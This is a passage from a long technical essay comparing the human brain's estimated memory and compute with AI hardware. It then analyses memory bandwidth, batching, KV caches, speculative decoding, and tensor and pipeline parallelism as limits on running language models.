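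AI Impacts suspects that communication is a bottleneck for the brain. As a computer grows, the number of connections it needs rises faster than the number of processors, and programs that resemble neural networks often have to wait for data. The group also roughly estimates that the brain spends at least a tenth of its energy carrying signals. That share doesn't show that communication is the bottleneck, though, because if evolution divided the brain's energy well, a little more energy would help about equally wherever it went.

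### A simulation without enough memory

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several methods of estimating this and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith trusts most assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 operations for each spike that crosses a synapse, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently.

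Carlsmith counts only operations. He assumes that the machine has enough memory and communication to keep its processors busy, and warns that a real computer would also have to meet those requirements. He notes that processing power is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling.

His example is a simulation of 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished in 2005. Storing the synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 TB, far more than Izhikevich had, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes Izhikevich as saying that one second of simulated activity took 50 days on 27 processors. That is 4.3 million times slower than a brain, though the regeneration accounts for only part of the delay.

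Izhikevich's brain simulation regenerated connections instead of storing them, which saved memory but took more time. A language model that discards its KV cache makes the same trade. But Izhikevich could regenerate the connections only because his program had a rule for producing them. No short rule could reproduce the synapses of a person who has learned a language and a profession, so a simulation of that person's brain would have to store what they had learned.

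### How much a person has learned

One byte per synapse is a guess about the brain's hardware. Estimates of memory based on how much a person knows are much smaller.

*The Jaguar Supercomputer* (Mahoney, 2009), a message to the SL4 list, puts human memory at 10^9 bits, or 125 MB. The figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who tested how well people recalled words, pictures, numbers and music. Mahoney interprets it to mean that an observer could tell 2^(10^9) brains apart by their behaviour. He contrasts this with the brain's 10^15 synapses. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory, recall deteriorates beyond about 0.15 bits per synapse. At that rate, the brain's synapses could hold about 19 TB, 150,000 times Landauer's figure.

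Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, made a larger estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 GB, and that it would still contain a hundred times as much general knowledge as any person. A person's general knowledge would therefore take up about 1 GB. He thinks at least 10% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

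As a check, he calculates that a person storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which struck him as rather high. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) puts the information rate of human conversation at about ten bits per second, with similar rates for playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube. At that rate, a person would accumulate only 1 GB in 25 years, even without sleeping or forgetting. Reaching Mahoney's figure over the same period would take 1.3 bits per second. But ten bits per second describes how fast people speak and act. People also learn to recognize faces and keep their balance, and little of that learning shows up in conversation, so the rate is not a firm limit on what the brain stores.

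In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper estimate to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text alone would take about 3 GB after compression. Peek also memorized telephone books, which are harder to compress.

### Why the storage estimates are so far apart

Moravec's 100 TB is 800,000 times Mahoney's 125 MB, but the two figures measure different things. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, shows how they can differ. Byrnes describes it as hundreds of thousands of small columns, each responsible for a tiny part of the field of view. All of them have to detect edges, and he thinks each has to learn to do so separately.

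If 200,000 columns each stored the same 1,000 bits about edges, their synapses would hold 200 million bits in total but only about 1,000 bits of distinct information. A computer program could store those 1,000 bits once and apply them to each part of the image in turn.

The program can save this memory because its processor is fast. A neuron produces at most about a thousand spikes per second, so the brain can't send the whole image through one column and needs all 200,000 columns at once. A chip that does billions of operations per second can reuse the same numbers for every part of the image. So the memory a machine needs depends partly on its speed, and the number of synapses in a brain reflects how slow neurons are as well as how much a person knows.

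Mahoney and Byrnes suggest other reasons why the brain might use many synapses for each bit. Extra copies protect against damage and noise. A muscle fibre is either on or off, so a smooth movement takes thousands of neurons that each control one fibre. A synapse also takes part in calculation, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Mahoney also points out an error in the other direction, since Landauer's recall tests do not cover what people learn about seeing and hearing.

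The memory a program needs can also differ from the amount a person knows. When another member of the list suggested that many different synapse settings might produce the same behaviour, Mahoney agreed that building *a* mind might take less than 10^9 bits, the figure for copying a particular person. Byrnes's second correction was that a machine that is still learning may need more memory than its present knowledge takes up. A network with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token has a large capacity but almost no knowledge. He suggests that a brain uses its spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. After training, a developer can often transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one.

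The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, so a small memory would need a faster processor. Byrnes replied that the brain's language areas do about 3 × 10^12 operations in the third of a second that a thought takes, while GPT-3 needs only about 3 × 10^11 for one forward and backward pass. On those numbers, GPT-3 is the more compact system and also does less arithmetic. But at six operations per parameter, the usual figure for training, GPT-3 needs about 10^12, so the difference is a factor of three instead of ten. Cannell may still be right, because the comparison also treats one pass through GPT-3, which produces only one token, as equal to a human thought.

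### The brain beside an AI processor

The table puts these estimates in the same units. AI Impacts and Carlsmith do not estimate memory, so their rows assume one byte per synapse. Mahoney's row uses Moravec's speed figure. The type of operation varies. Moravec counts computer instructions, AI Impacts counts spikes crossing synapses, and Carlsmith and Byrnes count arithmetic operations. The last two rows give the local memory and approximate peak speed of two Nvidia processors, the RTX 4090 (sold for gaming computers) and the H100.

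| Estimate or machine | Memory in bytes | Operations per second | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10^14 | 1 second |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 10^17 | 0.005 seconds |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 (assumed) | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 | 0.5 to 10 seconds |
| Carlsmith | 10^14 to 10^15 (assumed) | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 10 seconds |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 0.0001 seconds |
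| Byrnes, revised upper figure | 10^11 | 10^14 | 0.001 seconds |
| Mahoney | 1.25 × 10^8 | 10^14 (assumed) | about a millionth of a second |
| RTX 4090 | 2.4 × 10^10 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 0.0003 seconds |
| H100 | 8 × 10^10 | 10^15 | 0.00008 seconds |

Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the memory and speed of an H100, so its time constant is almost the same.

By Moravec's estimate, an H100 has ten times the speed of a brain but less than a thousandth of its memory. Matching the brain's 100 TB in local memory would take 1,250 H100s, which together would have 12,500 times its speed. Bostrom concluded that speed was the bottleneck because computers then had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. An H100 has less than a ten-thousandth as much, so memory is now the bottleneck even by his figures. A hundred H100s would provide his 10^17 operations per second, but holding a byte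 for every synapse would take 6,250.

Estimates based on knowledge lead to a different conclusion. A single H100 has enough memory and speed for Byrnes's 2023 figures, and 640 times the memory in Mahoney's estimate. Byrnes argued that an RTX 4090 would probably be enough to run an AI as capable as an outstanding scientist. Its memory could hold 10 GB but not his revised upper figure of 100 GB, though he says the revision did not change his view much. The comparison with the brain therefore suggests that local memory is scarcer than processing power only if a machine needs roughly a byte for every synapse. Even then, the shortage is not a hard limit, because a few large solid-state drives could hold 100 TB, although a processor reading at 7 GB per second would need about four hours to read it all once.

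A thought may require only a small part of what a mind has stored. In an example from Byrnes, Alice shows Bob a painting that resembles a silly drawing she once made of him. He doesn't see the likeness until she mentions the drawing, and then it is obvious. If his brain checked every memory several times a second, he would not have needed the reminder. A machine with a time constant of many seconds could therefore still respond quickly if it can find the right part of its memory without reading the rest.

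### Enough is not the same as necessary

The brain shows that some combination of memory and speed is enough for human intelligence. If these estimates are about right, a computer with the same resources and equally good software could match it. The estimates do not show that a computer would need as much memory as the brain, or the same ratio of memory to speed. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

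Imitating a machine in detail can take far more resources than doing the machine's job. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer struggled to imitate it exactly in real time on a PC with a thousand times the clock speed, though less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Bostrom gets 10^17 by assuming a simulation of every neuron, while Moravec gets 10^14 by assuming that programmers can find shortcuts. Nobody knows how much such shortcuts can save.

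Chess shows how misleading a comparison with the brain can be. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, counts the success of IBM's Deep Blue as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Since then, neural networks have played far better than any person with what Byrnes believes are fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses. Chess may be unusually easy for computers, and other tasks may make much better use of a human brain, but nobody can tell how much better by counting synapses.

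The brain also evolved under limits that do not apply to computers. Its signals travel slowly, it has to fit inside a skull, and it runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for slow signals. A computer with fast signals might need nothing like it. Evolution balanced memory against speed to suit these limits, and an engineer who pays for chips and electricity may do better with a different balance.

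We can only guess how far below the brain's resources a machine could go. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could probably program a 286, an Intel processor from 1982 that can address 16 MB of memory, to think as well and as fast as a person. Byrnes doubts that 16 MB could hold enough knowledge, and thinks the processor would be too slow to work out what was missing. He also cites an objection that a 286 could not do even a few operations on every pixel of live video. The video objection would not apply to a program that ran more slowly, but the machine, like the Commodore 64, would still need to look facts up elsewhere.

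## The speed at which memory can be read

Engineers today usually use "memory bottleneck" to mean that the data fit in the machine but the processor spends most of its time waiting for them. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), an outlook on AI hardware for the next decade, describes running language models as largely "memory bound" in this sense, because the processor has to read so many parameters and, with long texts, a large KV cache.

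In April 2001 Rogers illustrated the effect of slow memory with an imagined processor that can do 10 operations per second but receives enough data for only 3, so it does 3. If engineers make the processor three times as fast but supply only enough data for 4 operations per second, it does 4. He thought computers in 2001 were in roughly the same position as the faster processor.

Low bandwidth, like a weak processor, only delays the answer, so it isn't evidence for the hard limit in premise 2. Rogers himself called both processor speed and bandwidth "rate limiters".

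He also wrote that neither can replace the other. That is true of a fixed program, but programmers can often change a program so that it does more work with each byte it reads. Providers of language models overcome much of the shortage this way.

### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads, determines whether bandwidth or processing power limits its speed:

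attainable speed = the smaller of peak processing power and bandwidth × arithmetic intensity.

Engineers call this the *roofline* rule, because a graph of attainable speed against intensity slopes upward like a roof and then runs flat. A program on the slope runs faster only with more bandwidth, and one on the flat part runs faster only with more processing power.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies the rule to the H100, which can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. A program therefore has to do at least 295 operations per byte read (989 / 3.35) to keep the processor fully busy. A language model writing for one user does about one, so the processor can reach only about 0.3% of its peak speed.

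For Llama 3 70B, the arithmetic for one token would take 0.14 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed, while reading the 140 GB of parameters takes 42 milliseconds. The model needs two H100s, but this doubles both bandwidth and processing power, so the ratio stays the same. The H100's on-chip cache hardly helps because it holds only about 50 MB, and thousands of times as much other data passes through it before the processor needs the same parameter again. Rogers noted in 2001 that caches stop working well for programs with very large amounts of data.

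In their review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate how fast several processors could generate text for one user if reading the parameters were the only delay. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the limit is 24 tokens per second on H100s, 34 on H200s and 57 on B200s. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so its higher limit comes entirely from faster memory. A phone that reads memory at 77 GB per second could generate at most 19 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter. Patel and Singh say that current phones run at about this speed.

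### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The same model makes far better use of the processor when it reads a prompt. All the tokens of a prompt are available from the start, so the processor can fetch a parameter once and use it for every token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the processor does about 1,000 operations per byte fetched, and processing power becomes the limit. When the model writes, it cannot start on a token until it has chosen the previous one, so it has to read all the parameters again for each token.

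At the speed of one H100, reading 1,000 tokens takes about 0.14 seconds and writing 1,000 tokens takes 42 seconds, although the amount of arithmetic is nearly the same. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) find that Alibaba's model Qwen3 requires roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing tokens as when reading them.

Training is like reading a prompt because the computer has the whole text in advance, as Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). A company can therefore be short of processing power when it trains a model and short of bandwidth when it runs the finished model. Ma and Patterson think today's processors are poorly suited to writing answers because manufacturers designed them with training in mind. Some providers now use separate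 machines for reading prompts and writing answers.

### Sharing each read among many users

A provider can make better use of the processor by *batching*, or serving many users at once. The processor fetches each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every user's answer. With 100 users, it does about 100 operations per byte of parameters, and with 295 users it reaches the H100's limit.

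But each user has a separate KV cache, so every additional user adds data to read. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each stored key and value, which gives about 8 operations per byte of cache regardless of the number of users. By the roofline rule, a processor that worked only on these caches would use less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity.

The table applies these figures to eight H100s running Llama 3 70B for as many users as their 640 GB of memory can hold. It assumes that the chips always read and calculate at full speed and lose no time exchanging data.

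| Text per user | Users that fit | Tokens per second for all users | Share of arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,525 | 55,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 tokens | 152 | 6,400 | 13% |
| 100,000 tokens | 15 | 640 | 3% |

With 1,000 tokens per user, processing power is the limit. With 10,000 tokens, the caches of 152 users fill the memory, and reading them takes most of the time. Doubling the memory capacity would make room for 347 users, but the processors would read twice as much data for each round of tokens. Total output would rise by only 14%, and each user would wait twice as long for a token. Doubling the bandwidth would double the output. Bandwidth is therefore the limit here, unless it costs far more than capacity.

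In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of batching on an H100 with models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Raising the batch from one request to 256 increased the output of a 2.7-billion-parameter model only 34-fold, from 225 tokens per second to 7,607. They found that memory still limited output in large batches, where earlier studies had assumed that the processor had reached its computing limit. In the part of the program that reads the KV cache, delays in fetching data took up more than half of the processor's cycles.

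Extra memory capacity helped these small models little. The smallest nearly reached its maximum output using 40% of the memory available for caches. When Recasens and colleagues used the spare memory to run more copies of that model on the same processor, total output rose by 34%, because one copy could calculate while another waited for data. All the models were older designs that do not share keys and values between units, so newer models should gain more from batching.

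### An advantage for large providers

Batching works only if many people want answers at the same time. If each customer generates text for ten minutes a day, and demand is spread evenly over day and night, a provider needs about 42,000 customers to keep 295 conversations going. A mixture-of-experts model needs more customers because each token uses only some of its parameters. Li and colleagues note that recent models can leave up to 95% unused. At 95%, each expert processes tokens for about one user in twenty at any moment, so the provider would need about 850,000 customers for as many users to share each read.

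When a person runs a model alone at home, the computer has to read the parameters for every token, and no other users share that read. On the same hardware, this could make each token up to 295 times as expensive as it is for a provider with full batches and short texts. The difference is smaller in practice, because many customers send long texts and a provider cannot always fill its batches. A home user can also create a batch by having the model try the same problem thirty times at once.

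Large batches make each user wait longer. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, warn that requests may have to queue and that the caches take up more memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how much speed a provider must give up to reduce the cost per token. In its simplest model, this tradeoff arises because the network between processors is too slow. With a fast enough network, a single batch size would give both the lowest cost and the fastest answers.

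### Models that write long answers

Because their answers are so long, reasoning models spend nearly all their time in the phase that uses the processor least efficiently. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) studies this using a sample of 100,000 questions from a reasoning collection published by Meta. Most questions had between 50 and 150 tokens, while 45% of the answers had more than 5,000. At the H100's ceiling of 24 tokens per second, a 5,000-token answer takes about three and a half minutes.

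Arif and colleagues ran models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on up to eight H200 GPUs. The GPUs spent more than 99% of their time generating text. An 8-billion-parameter model used about 30% of the available memory bandwidth when reading prompts and 85% when generating text. A 405-billion-parameter model used about 20% and 65%.

Memory capacity also affected speed. When Arif and colleagues raised the limit on simultaneous conversations on one H200 from 1,000 to 10,000, the caches filled its memory almost immediately. The software had to suspend some conversations and later recompute discarded caches. The average time per token rose from 0.08 to 0.48 seconds. Total waiting time was shortest with a limit of about 2,000, because a lower limit made new users queue for longer.

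Two of the four researchers work for Micron, which sells memory, but one of their results suggests a different bottleneck. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, used only 50 to 60% of the memory bandwidth. Arif and colleagues think its processors were waiting for one another and for the router to send tokens to the right experts. Faster memory alone would help such a model less than it would help a model limited by bandwidth.

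Patel and Singh call memory, including its capacity, bandwidth and energy use, the "defining constraint" on AI hardware, and they expect reasoning models to make it tighter. According to figures they cite for an older generation of chips, fetching eight bytes from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 trillionths of a joule, while one arithmetic operation takes only a few. Their conclusion fits machines that write long answers, but they also say that processing power limits the reading of prompts. The evidence is thinner for large batches. *SLIM* (2026) notes that researchers broadly agree on what limits small batches but have rarely examined in detail what limits large batches with long texts.

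### Why latency is easier to hide

Rogers thought latency was a worse problem than bandwidth. He described the brain as having billions of slow channels with short delays, and a computer as having a few fast channels with long delays. In his view, a few fast channels are as good as many slow ones if they carry the same total amount of data, so computers were at a disadvantage because of their longer delays.

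For a language model, parallelism can hide most of this delay. Suppose a processor fetches data in 32-byte pieces and each piece takes 100 billionths of a second to arrive. If it waited for each piece before requesting the next, it would receive 320 MB per second, about a ten-thousandth of the H100's bandwidth. With about 10,000 requests under way at once, it can use the full bandwidth. It can make that many requests at once because an ordinary network uses its parameters in a fixed order, so the processor can request each piece long before using it.

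Parallelism cannot make up for low bandwidth, because once the connection to memory is full, further requests have to wait. Rogers's concern still applies to programs in which each request depends on the data returned by the previous one, because they incur the full delay at every step.

### What the remedies give up

*Speculative decoding* uses idle arithmetic capacity to read memory less often. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and replaces the wrong token with its own. If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each guess has an 80% chance of being right, the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens each time it reads its parameters. At 50%, it produces 1.9. Patel and Singh note that this does not change the probabilities of different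 outputs, so the quality stays the same. The machine also has to store and run the small model, and it wastes some arithmetic on wrong guesses. With one user, that capacity would have been idle anyway, but in a full batch the extra work slows down the other users.

Storing parameters in fewer bits also reduces the amount of data the processor has to read. At 4 bits per parameter, the H100's ceiling for a 70-billion-parameter model rises from 24 tokens per second to 96, though the model may lose some accuracy. *Gossamer* (2026) explains that compressing the KV cache lets more users' caches fit in memory and leaves the processor less to read for each token. Singh calculates that this compression hardly increases speed until the caches make up most of the data the processor reads. For a single user of Llama 3 70B, that happens only with texts of more than about 427,000 tokens.

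Another remedy is to keep the whole model in fast memory on the processor chips, but this memory holds much less. A chip from the American company Groq reads its own memory at about 80 TB per second but holds only 230 MB. According to Patel and Singh, running a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of these chips in nine racks. They generate around 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100. Together they hold 132 GB, less than the 140 GB the parameters need at two bytes each. Cerebras, another American company, makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer and fits 44 GB on it. Ma and Patterson consider on-chip memory insufficient on its own, since language models outgrew it and both companies later had to add external memory. Some customers still value the speed. Patel and Singh report that OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion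 of computing capacity from Cerebras.

Manufacturers can also put small processors inside the memory chips. In a Samsung design that Patel and Singh describe, these processors read data at 4.92 TB per second, while the memory's external connection carries 1.23 TB per second. But the processors take up space that could hold data, and they are much weaker than an ordinary AI processor. Ma and Patterson add that programmers have to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need data from one another. Ma and Patterson prefer to place the processors on a separate chip close to the memory. The pieces can then be as large as 16 to 32 GB, but bandwidth per watt is only two to five times that of standard memory, compared with five to ten times for processors inside the memory chips.

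Analog designs use electrical signals to multiply and add in the memory cells themselves. Xu and colleagues warn that converting these signals to and from digital form, and correcting for differences between cells, can cancel the energy savings. Analog designs are also poorly suited to reading a KV cache.

High-bandwidth flash, which the storage company SanDisk first proposed, uses the same kind of memory as a solid-state drive, but in stacks with a much faster connection. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB and deliver 1.6 TB per second. A stack of the high-bandwidth memory in current AI processors delivers data at the same rate but holds only about 48 GB. A single flash stack could store Llama 3 70B and read all its parameters in 85 milliseconds, while an ordinary solid-state drive takes 20 seconds. Each request would take several microseconds, longer than with high-bandwidth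 memory, but parallel requests could hide that delay. Flash wears out after repeated writing, however, so the machine would have to keep the constantly changing KV cache in another kind of memory.

*Diffusion* language models could avoid much of the problem. A diffusion model produces a rough version of all the tokens in a passage at once and then improves them in several rounds, so each time the processor reads a parameter, it can use it for the whole passage. Of the recent trends in language models that Ma and Patterson list, diffusion is the only one that increases the demand for processing power alone. A machine running such a model would gain much more from a faster processor than from faster memory.

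## Splitting one model's memory across a data centre

According to premise 4, memory on distant machines cannot replace local memory. Data centres provide a test of this over distances of a few metres, because the largest models no longer fit on one processor and have to be split across several. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) puts the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 795 GB and those of Kimi K2 at 1 TB. Recent high-end processors have 80 to 192 GB of memory each.

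Engineers who split a model across processors usually leave the parameters where they are. Each processor calculates with the part of the model in its own memory and sends only its results, which are tens of thousands of times smaller than the parameters. If the parameters had to move between processors, distributed memory would be much slower than local memory. In a machine with eight H200s, each processor can receive 450 GB per second from the others, so bringing the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B to one processor would take about 0.3 seconds for every token, compared with 42 milliseconds from an H100's local memory.

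### Four ways to divide a model

The simplest method is to divide the model by layer, which is called *pipeline parallelism*. Two H100s can each hold 40 of Llama's 80 layers. The first processor works through its layers and passes a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB, to the second. The first can't start on the next token until the second has finished the current one. One of the two is therefore always idle, and a single user gets an answer no faster than from one processor with enough memory. With two groups of users, both processors can work at once, so total output doubles.

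*Tensor parallelism* divides every layer among all the processors. *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced the usual way of doing this for language models. In one part of each layer, parallel heads refer back to earlier tokens, so each processor takes some of the heads and stores their keys and values. The other part multiplies the layer's list of numbers by one large table of parameters and then multiplies the result by a second table. Each processor holds some columns of the first table and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications on its own. This produces a list of 8,192 numbers on each processor, but each number is only one term of a sum. The processors must add their lists together in an exchange called an *all-reduce*, and all of them need the total before they can continue.

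All the processors work on every token, so eight of them read the parameters eight times as fast as one. Llama 3 70B has eight heads that store keys and values, one for each processor in an eight-processor machine. With sixteen processors, the two in each pair would have to store copies of the same keys and values or divide the text between them.

A mixture-of-experts model can be split in a third way, by putting different experts on different processors. At each layer, the router sends a token's list of numbers to the processors that hold the chosen experts, and they send their results back. Llama 3 70B has no experts, so its operator cannot split it this way.

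Finally, each processor can store a *shard*, or fraction, of every layer and fetch the rest from the others just before using it. This saves memory, but as *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) points out, it does not reduce the amount of calculation each processor does. With eight processors, each would also have to fetch seven-eighths of Llama for every token, which would take about 270 milliseconds at 450 GB per second.

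The same fetch is practical in training because a processor can use the fetched data for thousands of tokens. If each processor works on 16,000 tokens of its own text, the arithmetic for its predictions alone takes 2.3 seconds at an H100's peak speed. The processor can fetch the next layer while it calculates with the current one. Sharding therefore tolerates latency well but needs a lot of bandwidth.

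### Counting the exchanges

*KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language models in use, counts two all-reduces per layer, one after each of the layer's two parts. Llama's 80 layers therefore require 160 all-reduces per token, which add 1.6 milliseconds if each takes 10 microseconds. If the model is instead divided by layer over eight processors, data crosses only seven boundaries between them for each token, and the last processor must send the chosen token back to the first.

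The table shows how long eight H100s would take to generate one token for one user. This is the time to read the parameters (5.2 milliseconds when all eight read at once, 42 when they read one after another) plus the time for the exchanges.

| Time for one exchange | Model divided within layers | Model divided by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 6.0 milliseconds | 42 milliseconds |
| 10 microseconds | 6.8 milliseconds | 42 milliseconds |
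| 100 microseconds | 21 milliseconds | 43 milliseconds |
| 1 millisecond | 165 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |

Splitting a model by layer tolerates delay far better than splitting it within layers. Splitting within layers is faster only when an exchange between processors takes less than about a quarter of a millisecond, so engineers use it only among processors that are close together.

Inside one machine, actual delays are well below that. *SiFAR* (2026) measured 5.11 microseconds for an all-reduce of 8 KB among eight H200s. The processors spent 3.15 of those microseconds at barriers, where each must wait for all the others to arrive. Delays between machines also depend on the software. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's standard communication library was much faster than a rival inside a machine, but took 1.5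 to 2 times as long as the rival between machines for messages of 512 KB to 1 MB.

*KernelSight-LM* estimates the time for an all-reduce among P processors as

t = α + (2(P − 1)/P) × (m/β),

where m is the size of the message, β the bandwidth of the links and α a fixed delay for starting and synchronizing. For Llama's 16 KB, eight processors and 450 GB per second, the second term is only 0.06 microseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from α. Faster links would hardly help a model that is writing for one user.

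When the model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each message grows to 16 MB and takes 64 microseconds to transfer. The 160 exchanges then take about 10 milliseconds, compared with 18 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed. In this phase, low bandwidth between the processors causes most of the communication delay.

### Sandberg's ratio

Whether a delay matters depends on how much work a processor does between exchanges. In December 1999 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the Extropians list, published a ratio for comparing the two. Hanson (1999), in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, announced the article to the list. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, was asking how large a computer could grow, up to the size of a planet, before signal delays interfered with its thinking. He defined

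S = length / (signal speed × time for one step),

which is the delay across the system divided by the time one part needs for a single step.

For the human brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives an S of 1. He estimated S at 0.001 to 0.01 for a microprocessor of the time and about 3 for the Internet. An undated later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, assumes slower signals on the chip and gets about 0.3 for a microprocessor.

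The next table applies the formula to current hardware, assuming that signals cross a chip at a tenth of the speed of light and travel through cables at two-thirds of it. One column uses a single H100 clock cycle as the step, and the other uses the 33 microseconds that each of eight H100s spends reading parameters between two all-reduces.

| System | Signal delay | S for one clock cycle | S for Llama 3 70B |
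|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 3 cm | 1 nanosecond | 2 | 0.00003 |
| Rack, 2 m | 10 nanoseconds | 20 | 0.0003 |
| Building, 200 m | 1 microsecond | 2,000 | 0.03 |

A program that needed an answer from across the building at every clock cycle would spend almost all its time waiting. Llama needs one far less often, so the speed of light is not what limits a model divided across a data centre. The 5.11-microsecond delay in *SiFAR* is about 500 times as long as a signal takes to cross a rack, mostly because of switches, software and barriers. With this delay, S is about 0.15.

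If the processors can do nothing else during an exchange, they spend S/(1 + S) of their time on exchanges, which is 13% when S is 0.15. If an exchange across a building took 50 microseconds, S would be 1.5 and the share would be 60%. With the same delay, S would be only 0.01 if the model were divided by layer, because each processor works for 5.2 milliseconds before passing anything on.

Sandberg suggested that large minds could cope with delays by being modular. In the brain, he wrote, low-level systems do most of the processing quickly, while slower, higher-level ones intervene when needed. Engineers now arrange processors in a similar hierarchy. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s, it divided each layer among 8 processors in one machine, divided the layers among 16 machines, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text.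 The processors that exchange data most often are closest together. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes systems that combine up to five kinds of division to train models with trillions of parameters.

### Why each added processor helps less

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much extra processors can help. In what engineers now call *Amdahl's law*, if a share s of the work must run on one processor, P processors speed up the job by a factor of

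1 / (s + (1 − s)/P).

If 5% of the work cannot be divided, 100 processors finish it only 17 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can finish it more than 20 times as fast.

The exchanges between processors have a similar effect, although a single processor would not need them. Adding processors shortens Llama's reading time of 42 milliseconds, but not the 1.6 milliseconds of exchanges. Eight H100s are therefore about 6 times as fast as one with enough memory would be, 32 are 14 times as fast, and 128 are 22 times as fast. The limit is 26 times, and it is lower in practice because an all-reduce takes longer with more processors. According to *Inference economics of language models*, an all-reduce among R processors takes 2(R − 1) hops when they pass data around a ring.

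*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, calculates a similar decline. It estimates that Llama 3 70B would write 486 tokens per second for one user on 8 chips and about 2,100 on 128 chips, so 16 times the hardware gives 4.3 times the speed. The study assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds on the larger system, so exchanges take up about three-quarters of the time per token there. If each exchange took the 5.11 microseconds that *SiFAR* measured on eight processors, the larger system would write only about 750 tokens per second.

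Davies and colleagues also found that, with today's memory, 128 chips with slow exchanges serve a single user of the 405-billion-parameter Llama faster than 8 chips with very fast ones. The model takes so long to read that the extra memory bandwidth of 128 chips saves more time than the slow exchanges add. This advantage depends on local memory being fairly slow. If memory were 30 times faster, the exchanges would take up most of the time, and they would have to take about a microsecond for the faster memory to be worth having. Premise 4 could therefore become more accurate as local memory improves, unless networks improve with it.

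### Waiting for the slowest processor

At a barrier, one late processor holds up all the others. If each processor has a 1% chance of being late at a given step, there is an 8% chance that at least one of 8 will be late. With 100 processors the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 almost every step is delayed.

Mixtures of experts have a more regular cause of delay, because the router chooses some experts more often than others. Oliveira and colleagues simulated five such models and one ordinary model, each on the fewest Nvidia B200s that could hold it (four to eight). With one to four users and long texts, the processors spent 51 to 79% of the time for each token waiting at barriers. Data transfers held up the calculation for less than 10% of the time.

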